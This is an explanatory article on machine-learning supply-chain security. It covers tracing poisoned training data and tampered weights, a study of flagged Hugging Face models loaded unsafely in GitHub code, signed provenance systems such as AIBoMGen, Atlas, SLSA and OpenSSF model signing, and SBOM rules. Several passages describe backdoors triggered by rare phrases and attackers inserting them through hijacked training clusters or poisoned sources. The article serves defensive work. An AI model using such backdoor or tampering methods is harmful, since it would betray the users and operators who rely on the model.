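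To look for poisoning, an investigator needs the data as it was when the model was trained and a record of where each part came from and when. Tools such as DVC and lakeFS can save a fixed version of a dataset. The investigator can then compare that version with the original sources, look for groups of unusual examples and find out who added them.

A saved dataset proves only which examples the run used. If the attacker changed the source before the developer collected it, the saved copy will contain the poisoned version and its hash will still match. Without a saved copy, an investigator has to test the finished model's behaviour, and a test will reveal the missing allergies only if it mentions the right drug.

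### Altered weights

An intruder who can write to the folder where a model is stored can change the weights by replacing the file or training the model a little further. This leaves the code, the data and the package list unchanged.

A hash taken at the end of training reveals only later changes. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a matching hash can't confirm that the training procedure in the developer's documents produced the weights. An outsider can sometimes make the equivalent check for ordinary software by rebuilding the program and comparing the two files, but repeating a training run gives different weights even if nobody has tampered with anything.

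They note, however, that converting a file to another format typically gives identical results from identical inputs. This makes some of the later stages in a model's history much easier to check than the first. In the hospital example, a volunteer merged an adapter into Olmo 3 7B and converted the result to run on laptops. If the clinic knew the volunteer's settings and software versions, it could repeat the conversion, and perhaps the merging, from the same inputs. A file identical to the volunteer's would show that nobody had altered the weights in between. A different file would be harder to interpret, because an unrecorded software version could also explain the difference.

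An investigator can't check the hospital's fine-tuning this way, and would have to rely on saved checkpoints, access logs, and tests that compare the model's answers before and after each stage. Such tests may reveal a broad change in behaviour, but they can easily miss one triggered by a rare phrase.

### Flagged models in public code

A model can also be dangerous because of what is in its files, which artifact scanning checks. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) studied what happens to models after a scanner flags them. They used 16,977 flagged Hugging Face models from a database run by Protect AI, a security company, as of January 2026.

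The flags cover three kinds of threat: code that may run when someone loads the file, code that may run when someone uses the model, and hidden changes to the model's design that make it misbehave on certain inputs. The researchers searched GitHub for each model's exact name. They also looked for models fine-tuned from the flagged ones, and for Spaces, which are web applications hosted by Hugging Face.

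| Where the flagged models appeared | Flagged models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 occurrences in 5,040 repositories |
| GitHub repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Parents of fine-tuned models | 136 (0.8%) | 419 fine-tuned models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 Spaces |

These figures measure how widely developers mention flagged models, which is weak evidence of how many people attackers have harmed. The most-mentioned model, with 976 occurrences in 350 repositories, is a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests. The flags come from one vendor, so they are best treated as leads until somebody has examined the files.

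The next most-mentioned model, lxyuan/distilbert-student, classifies the sentiment of text. It has more than 655,000 downloads and appears in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. The scanner flagged it for a pickle file. Other developers have fine-tuned 24 models from it, and only four of those have switched to safetensors. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, so the lack of a flag on them is little evidence that they are safe.

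Nguyen and colleagues then examined how programs load flagged models. They kept only Python files that were not tests, which left 1,156 files in 817 of the original 5,040 repositories. None of the common patterns in this code checked the model's hash or origin.

In the most common frameworks, researchers found 554 places where code loaded a flagged model in a way relevant to that model's threat, and they classified 553 of them as vulnerable.

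| How the code loaded the model | Places |
|---|---|
| Used a function with no protection against harmful pickle files | 272 |
| Left out or turned off such a protection | 261 |
| Used Keras without its safe-mode setting | 16 |
| Loaded an unsafe TensorFlow file directly | 4 |

The figure of 553 out of 554 is probably too high, because the researchers counted code that only leaves out a safety setting. PyTorch turns on its protection by default from version 2.6, so some of the 261 calls would be safe on an up-to-date machine. The Keras documentation they cite warns about setting safe mode to "False", which is different from leaving it unset. The 48 places where developers explicitly allowed a model to run its own code are clearer evidence of carelessness.

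Upstream scanning could not have produced this list of models. Scanners can flag a model trained with fully updated packages if its weights are saved as a pickle file with a suspicious import. They can also find nothing to flag in a safetensors file from a developer who trained with the 2023 version of transformers, even though that version matches dozens of vulnerability records.

This study did not look at the packages used in training, so it can't show whether developers with outdated packages also publish more dangerous files. Knowing a model's parent is also little help in predicting whether the model will be flagged. Of the 3,765 flagged models that name a parent, only 57 (1.5%) have a flagged parent. An operator who wants to know whether a model's files are safe to load has to scan those files, however clean the developer's training environment was.

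## Recording the build while it happens

Much of the uncertainty in an upstream scan comes from reconstructing a training run after it has ended. A training platform could avoid this by recording, during the run, the commit of the training code, the exact packages, the container image, and hashes of the data and the finished weights. The platform would then sign the record with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key could detect later changes to the record.

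Ordinary software projects already make such records when they build a release. The attestations that helped investigators trace the Ultralytics attack are an example. Google (2023) proposed treating a training run as a kind of build, so that the same methods would apply to models.

### How AIBoMGen records a run

*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype of such a platform from Ghent University and the research centre imec. A training job goes through five steps.

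1. A developer submits a dataset, a starting model and settings, such as the number of epochs (passes through the data).
2. A scheduler gives the job to a worker, which downloads the files and trains the model in a container.
3. The worker notes the settings, the container image and the computing resources that the job uses.
4. After training, the worker hashes the inputs and outputs, including the model, its test results and the logs. It puts the hashes in a signed statement in the format of in-toto, a framework for recording the steps of a software process.
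5. The worker writes an AIBOM in CycloneDX format that refers to this statement, signs the AIBOM and uploads everything to storage.

The developer can't submit any code. The platform runs only its own approved workflows, which train TensorFlow models to classify items or predict numbers from tables and images. Nobody could have trained Olmo 3 or StarCoder this way, but the restriction stops developers from running arbitrary code on the worker, which would let them falsify the record.

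The AIBOM has no commit for a developer's training script because there is no such script. It also doesn't include a hash of the platform's own code, though Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest adding one. It identifies the installed packages mainly through the container image, so an investigator needs a copy of that image to list them later.

Making the AIBOM took about 0.4 seconds regardless of how long training lasted. That was 3% of the training time for a job with 5 epochs and less than 0.2% for one with 100. These were small jobs on one computer with a consumer graphics card, and hashing takes longer for larger files. At four bytes per token, the 5.93 trillion tokens in Olmo 3's first training stage would fill about 24 terabytes. Hashing that data in a single process at one gigabyte a second would take about six and a half hours, which is still short compared with the time needed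 for a training run of that size.

### What the signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the platform's key signed this AIBOM and that nobody has changed it since. If the hash of a downloaded model matches the one in the AIBOM, the model is the file that the platform recorded as the output of that job. A verifier can check the dataset and the starting model the same way.

The verifier still has to trust the platform's operator to run the workflow it describes and protect the key. The prototype signs everything with one key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could produce a convincing AIBOM for any model. The verifier also relies on the container to confine a malicious model file and on the login service to keep out unauthorized users. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer-protection agency could back such a platform, which would at least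 separate the operator from the developers whose models it records.

A signature is not evidence that the inputs were good, because the platform would also accept and sign for poisoned data in the correct format.

AIBoMGen checks for known flaws periodically rather than during each job. A separate container runs Trivy on the workers' images, and the AIBOM includes a summary of the results. The latest scan may predate the job, and it can find only flaws that were public when it ran. The image's identity is more useful in the long run, because flaws in language-model packages typically take more than four years to get a vulnerability record.

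*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs inside a job's container and checks packages during the job. It intercepts the program's imports and looks up each dependency in OSV and the NVD. It can therefore detect packages whose names the program builds at runtime, which a search of the source code may miss. In tests based on a model that predicts cancer outcomes, 96.2% of its vulnerability matches were correct, though this figure doesn't measure how many vulnerabilities it missed.

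### Other ways to tie a model to its origins

*AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and colleagues, 2026) starts with information that developers already keep. Many teams use MLflow, a program that logs the settings and results of training runs. AIGen collects these logs, adds information from GitHub, Kaggle and Hugging Face, and uses a language model to write the descriptive fields. It produces an AIBOM in SPDX 3.0, the main alternative to CycloneDX.

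The researchers added MLflow to eight open-source projects and rated the 124 fields that AIGen produced. They judged 59% to be free of errors and another 32% to have only minor omissions. Settings and test results copied from MLflow were consistently accurate, but the language model sometimes invented details. Invented details are tolerable in a description of a model's purpose but would be dangerous in a package version. The researchers don't describe any of AIGen's four data collectors as listing installed packages, though a user could write a plugin that does.

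Pepe and colleagues don't describe a signing step for AIGen. In their introduction they credit AIGen with signed attestations, but they cite AIBoMGen, so they probably confused the two names. A reader of an AIGen record therefore has to trust whoever ran the tool, since that person could have edited the logs.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) addresses the case where a developer rents computers from a company it doesn't fully trust. Training runs in a trusted execution environment, an area of memory that the processor isolates from the rest of the machine. Before training starts, the hardware measures the firmware and software. Afterwards, Atlas signs the hashes of the inputs and outputs with a key generated inside this environment.

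Each Atlas record also contains the hash of every input's record, so a verifier can follow the hashes from a finished model back through fine-tuning to data preparation. In preliminary tests, which included fine-tuning the language model BERT, Atlas added less than 8% to the training time.

**SLSA** (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for ordinary software builds. Its build record lists the output files, the type of build, the user-supplied settings, the platform and the dependencies. At the highest of its three levels, the list of user-supplied settings must be complete, but the list of dependencies remains "best effort". If a package isn't on that list, an investigator can't conclude that the build machine didn't have it.

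A draft extension to SLSA would record each package as it enters an organisation. SLSA's *Dependency Provenance* requires every such record to name the index that supplied the package. In the torchtriton case, this would have shown which package an organisation had received, because the malicious package and the real one had the same name but came from different indexes. The draft makes scans for known flaws optional at every level.

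At the top level, the draft also requires the organisation to keep its signing key away from any process that runs code from the packages. Malware such as LiteLLM 1.82.8 steals credentials, and if it found the signing key on a training machine, the attackers could sign false records.

In the **OpenSSF Model Signing** format, a publisher lists the hash of every file in a model and signs the list. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* that one signature can cover the weights, configuration and tokenizer together. A user can then tell if someone has swapped only the configuration file. NVIDIA uses this format to sign the models it hosts in its own catalogue.

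The signature identifies the publisher but doesn't record how the model was trained. In OpenSSF's *Signing the Future* (2026), Mihai Maruseac, who leads the group behind the format, mentions interns who sabotaged other interns' training jobs by altering a checkpoint. If the developer had resumed from that checkpoint and signed the final weights, the signature would still have been valid.

| System | What it ties together | Who vouches for it |
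|---|---|---|
| AIBoMGen | Data, starting model, settings, container image and trained model | The training platform |
| AIGen | Training logs and descriptions from several websites | Nobody: it has no signature |
| Atlas | Inputs, outputs, the state of the machine and the records of earlier stages | The processor and the Atlas service |
| SLSA build record | Output, settings, platform and known dependencies | The build platform |
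| OpenSSF Model Signing | All the files of one model | The publisher |

The SLSA record comes closest to what an investigator needs for an upstream scan, provided the developer fills in the dependency list. Model signing adds a way to confirm that the deployed files are the ones in the record.

### Searching old builds for a new flaw

Suppose the hospital group in the earlier example had fine-tuned Olmo 3 7B on a platform that kept full records. A simplified record might look like this, with shortened hashes:

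```
Output
  adapter.safetensors            sha256 4b1f...
Inputs
  training code                  commit 7c2e...
  container image                sha256 e90a...
  discharge-letters.jsonl        sha256 18d3...
  Olmo 3 7B files                sha256 a65c...
  pkg:pypi/torch@2.9.1
  pkg:pypi/transformers@4.57.1
  (all other installed packages)
Run
  platform                       hospital-cluster-2
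  finished                       2025-12-09 14:20 UTC
Signature                        (made with the platform's key)
```

The hospital could publish this record without publishing its script, because the commit identifier doesn't reveal the code.

CVE-2026-4372, the flaw that lets a hostile config.json make transformers download and run code, became public after this run. Its record covers every version before 5.3.0. To find the affected models, the hospital searches its stored records:

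1. Select every run with a transformers version below 5.3.0.
2. List the hashes of the files those runs produced.
3. Find any other run that used one of those files as an input, and add its outputs to the list.
4. Repeat the third step until it adds nothing new.
5. Compare the list with the hashes of the models in use.

With four models, the search might give these results.

| Model | Transformers version | Starting files | Result |
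|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge-letter adapter | 4.57.1 | Olmo 3 7B | Made with an affected version |
| Merged and quantized copy | 5.3.0 | The adapter and Olmo 3 7B | Descends from the adapter |
| Referral-letter classifier | 5.3.0 | None | No match |
| Appointment-reminder model | No package list | None | Unknown |

A search of package versions alone would have missed the merged copy, because the volunteer who made it used a patched version. The search can find that model only if the volunteer also kept a record and the hospital can read it. The results should list the fourth model as "unknown", because leaving it out would suggest that it was safe.

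The record also helps the hospital judge whether the matched flaw could have affected the run. An attacker could have exploited it only if the training script loaded a model with a hostile configuration file. The record identifies the exact Olmo files that the run loaded, so the hospital can open their config.json and check it for an unfamiliar repository name. If there is none, and the script loaded no other model, an attacker could not have used this flaw against the run.

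The same search works for malicious releases, so a record that lists LiteLLM 1.82.8 is still useful after PyPI has deleted the package. To find libraries hidden inside packages, such as the copy of libwebp in Pillow, the hospital would need to scan the container image again with better tools. It would have to keep the image itself, because a hash identifies an image but can't be used to recreate it.

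Maruseac describes a similar search as a goal for the next few years. An OpenSSF project called GUAC would gather signed records into one graph. In OpenSSF's example, someone marks a dataset as out of date, and GUAC lists all the models that need retraining. The graph could also generate AIBOMs automatically.

### Where SPDX and CycloneDX put the information

A search across organisations needs records in a common format. Both main inventory formats can list the training code and its packages, but neither requires producers to include them.

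| Information | SPDX 3.0 | CycloneDX, since version 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | The source address and hash in a "build" entry | The "formulation" section, which describes how something was made |
| Packages used in training | Package entries linked to the build as inputs or tools | Components listed inside "formulation" |
| Packages the product needs | Package entries linked by "depends on" | The main component list and the "dependencies" section |
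| Description of training | A free-text field for the model | The model card |

In CycloneDX, a valid entry for a model needs only a type and a name. SPDX requires more identifying details for an AI model, but the training information field and the build entry are both optional. A file can therefore pass a format check without listing any packages from the training machine.

The distinction between the second and third rows of the table affects what a scanner reports. If a producer puts the training packages in the main component list, an ordinary scanner will report their flaws as though they were flaws in the product. If the producer puts them under "formulation", a scanner that reads only the main list will ignore them. An upstream scanner has to read both and label the results from each differently.

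The standard fields don't cover everything developers want to record. Radanliev and colleagues, for example, added their own CycloneDX fields for the hashes of the job's container and its output. Other tools may not be able to interpret these fields.

### The objection that nobody can repeat the run

A matching hash doesn't prove that the recorded procedure produced the weights. An outsider can't check this by repeating the run, because repeated runs can produce different weights. Cesarano and Monperrus attribute these differences partly to how computers round numbers. In Python, for example, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics cards may add numbers in a different order each time, and the tiny differences grow over millions of training steps.

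Cesarano and Monperrus describe an attacker who takes over a legitimate training cluster and produces a model with a hidden backdoor. The platform signs the record as usual, so every signature check succeeds. An outsider who repeats the training will get a different hash, but this doesn't reveal the attack, because repeating an honest run would also produce a different hash. They conclude that SLSA and in-toto only move the problem, because the outsider now has to trust the system that signed the record.

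This objection is correct, and it limits what a record can prove about tampering. But it matters much less when searching for old package versions. If the hospital's platform had not been compromised on the day of the run, its package list is accurate whether or not anyone can reproduce the weights. The objection is serious if an attacker controlled the platform, and that is also when an investigator most needs the record.

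Atlas uses trusted hardware to reduce the number of people who could forge a record. The signing key comes from an isolated environment, and the hardware reports which software started there. An employee of the cloud company can't simply run a different program and sign the expected result.

The hardware will confirm that the approved image is running even if that image includes a vulnerable version of transformers, which an attacker may still exploit. The investigator therefore needs the package list as well as the hardware's report.

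Most training calculations run on graphics cards, and Spoczynski and colleagues say support for verifying these cards is still a gap. They also exclude physical attacks and side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets from signs such as timing. Vandendriessche and colleagues note that researchers have found side-channel flaws in the Intel technology that Atlas uses. Cesarano and Monperrus consider hardware verification promising, but say it doesn't yet exist at the scale of the largest training runs. An OpenSSF group with members from Intel and Purdue University is working on the integrity of models on graphics cards.

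Atlas sends its records to a transparency log, which accepts new entries but doesn't allow changes to old ones. The log hashes its entries in pairs, then repeats this with the results until a single hash represents the whole log. Changing an old entry would change that final hash, so anyone who had saved the earlier hash could detect the change.

Suppose a developer learns in June that a package used in March had a serious flaw. The developer could replace the package list in a private record and sign the new version, but a public log would still contain the March entry. However, the log only preserves what somebody submitted, even if it was false.

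Cesarano and Monperrus suggest relying on signed evidence of the procedure only for the training steps, and comparing hashes to check repeatable steps such as data cleaning and quantization. Checkers could also repeat a training run several times and see whether the published model falls within the normal range of results. This would be extremely expensive for a large model, and a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase might not show up in the comparison.

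### Models with several parents

The second part of the KTH argument concerns a model's ancestry. A merged model has several parent models. A distilled model learns to imitate a larger one, so it depends on both that model and the examples it learned from. The parent models may belong to different companies, each with reasons to keep its methods secret. Cesarano and Monperrus also want the record to include decisions, such as the test score a candidate model needed before release, because changing that threshold can change which model people receive.

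SLSA's format can describe a merge of several parent models. Its general model allows one attestation to link to many artifacts, and its build record has a list of dependencies that could include each parent. The claim that SLSA and in-toto can represent only steps with a single parent therefore seems too strong. It is harder to get every company in the chain to publish a record and to decide how much each company has to reveal.

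Another obstacle is that the current model-signing format allows only one statement per file, so a model with a long history could come with dozens of signature files. Version 2 is meant to combine them. One proposal puts each statement on its own line, but Maruseac points out that someone could then delete a line, such as one naming a parent model the publisher would rather not disclose.

A verifier also has to decide how far back to look. An artifact's SLSA level doesn't cover its dependencies, so a carefully recorded fine-tuning run can start from a model with no record. The OpenSSF group that is extending Atlas is also studying this question.

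### What laws and official guidance require

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is the only binding text among those discussed here. According to CISA's summary, it requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in the technical documentation. Trent (2026) adds in *SBOMs Under Pressure* that the SBOM must be machine-readable and cover at least the top-level dependencies. Authorities can ask to see it, but the manufacturer has no general duty to publish it. The requirement applies from 11 December 2027.

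The Act concerns the components in a product. A company that sells a medical program with a built-in language model would have to list the software that runs the model, but not the packages on the cluster that trained it, unless the product also contains them. Even for the product itself, the minimum required list leaves out transitive dependencies such as urllib3.

The Act's reporting rules may also cover the training environment. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents. According to the Act's preamble, severe incidents can include those that affect a manufacturer's development or production processes and increase the risk to users. A break-in at a training cluster could meet that description. A manufacturer with good build records would find it much easier to work out which products to include in the report.

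American guidance is voluntary. The July 2026 document from CISA and 17 partner agencies covers all software, including AI software, and states that it creates no new requirements. It adds a signature, a hash for each component and the stage at which the inventory was made to the 2021 version. It also recommends that producers mark unknown information explicitly, which would help with cases like the appointment-reminder model. But any extra information needed for AI is outside its scope, and it doesn't recommend that a model's producer list the packages used in training.

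The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's guidance, also voluntary, comes closest to covering the training environment. Its section on models is meant to describe how each model's weights were produced, and includes an entry for training properties. Producers can name the companies involved in pretraining and fine-tuning and use commit hashes as identifiers. But even producers who follow the guidance don't have to list the software packages used in training.

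A buyer who wants such a list can ask for it in the contract. SLSA already suggests this approach for ordinary software, where a customer can require a supplier to meet one of the SLSA levels and have an outside auditor confirm that it does. For a model, the contract could also require the supplier to keep the container image and to search its build records whenever a serious flaw becomes public.
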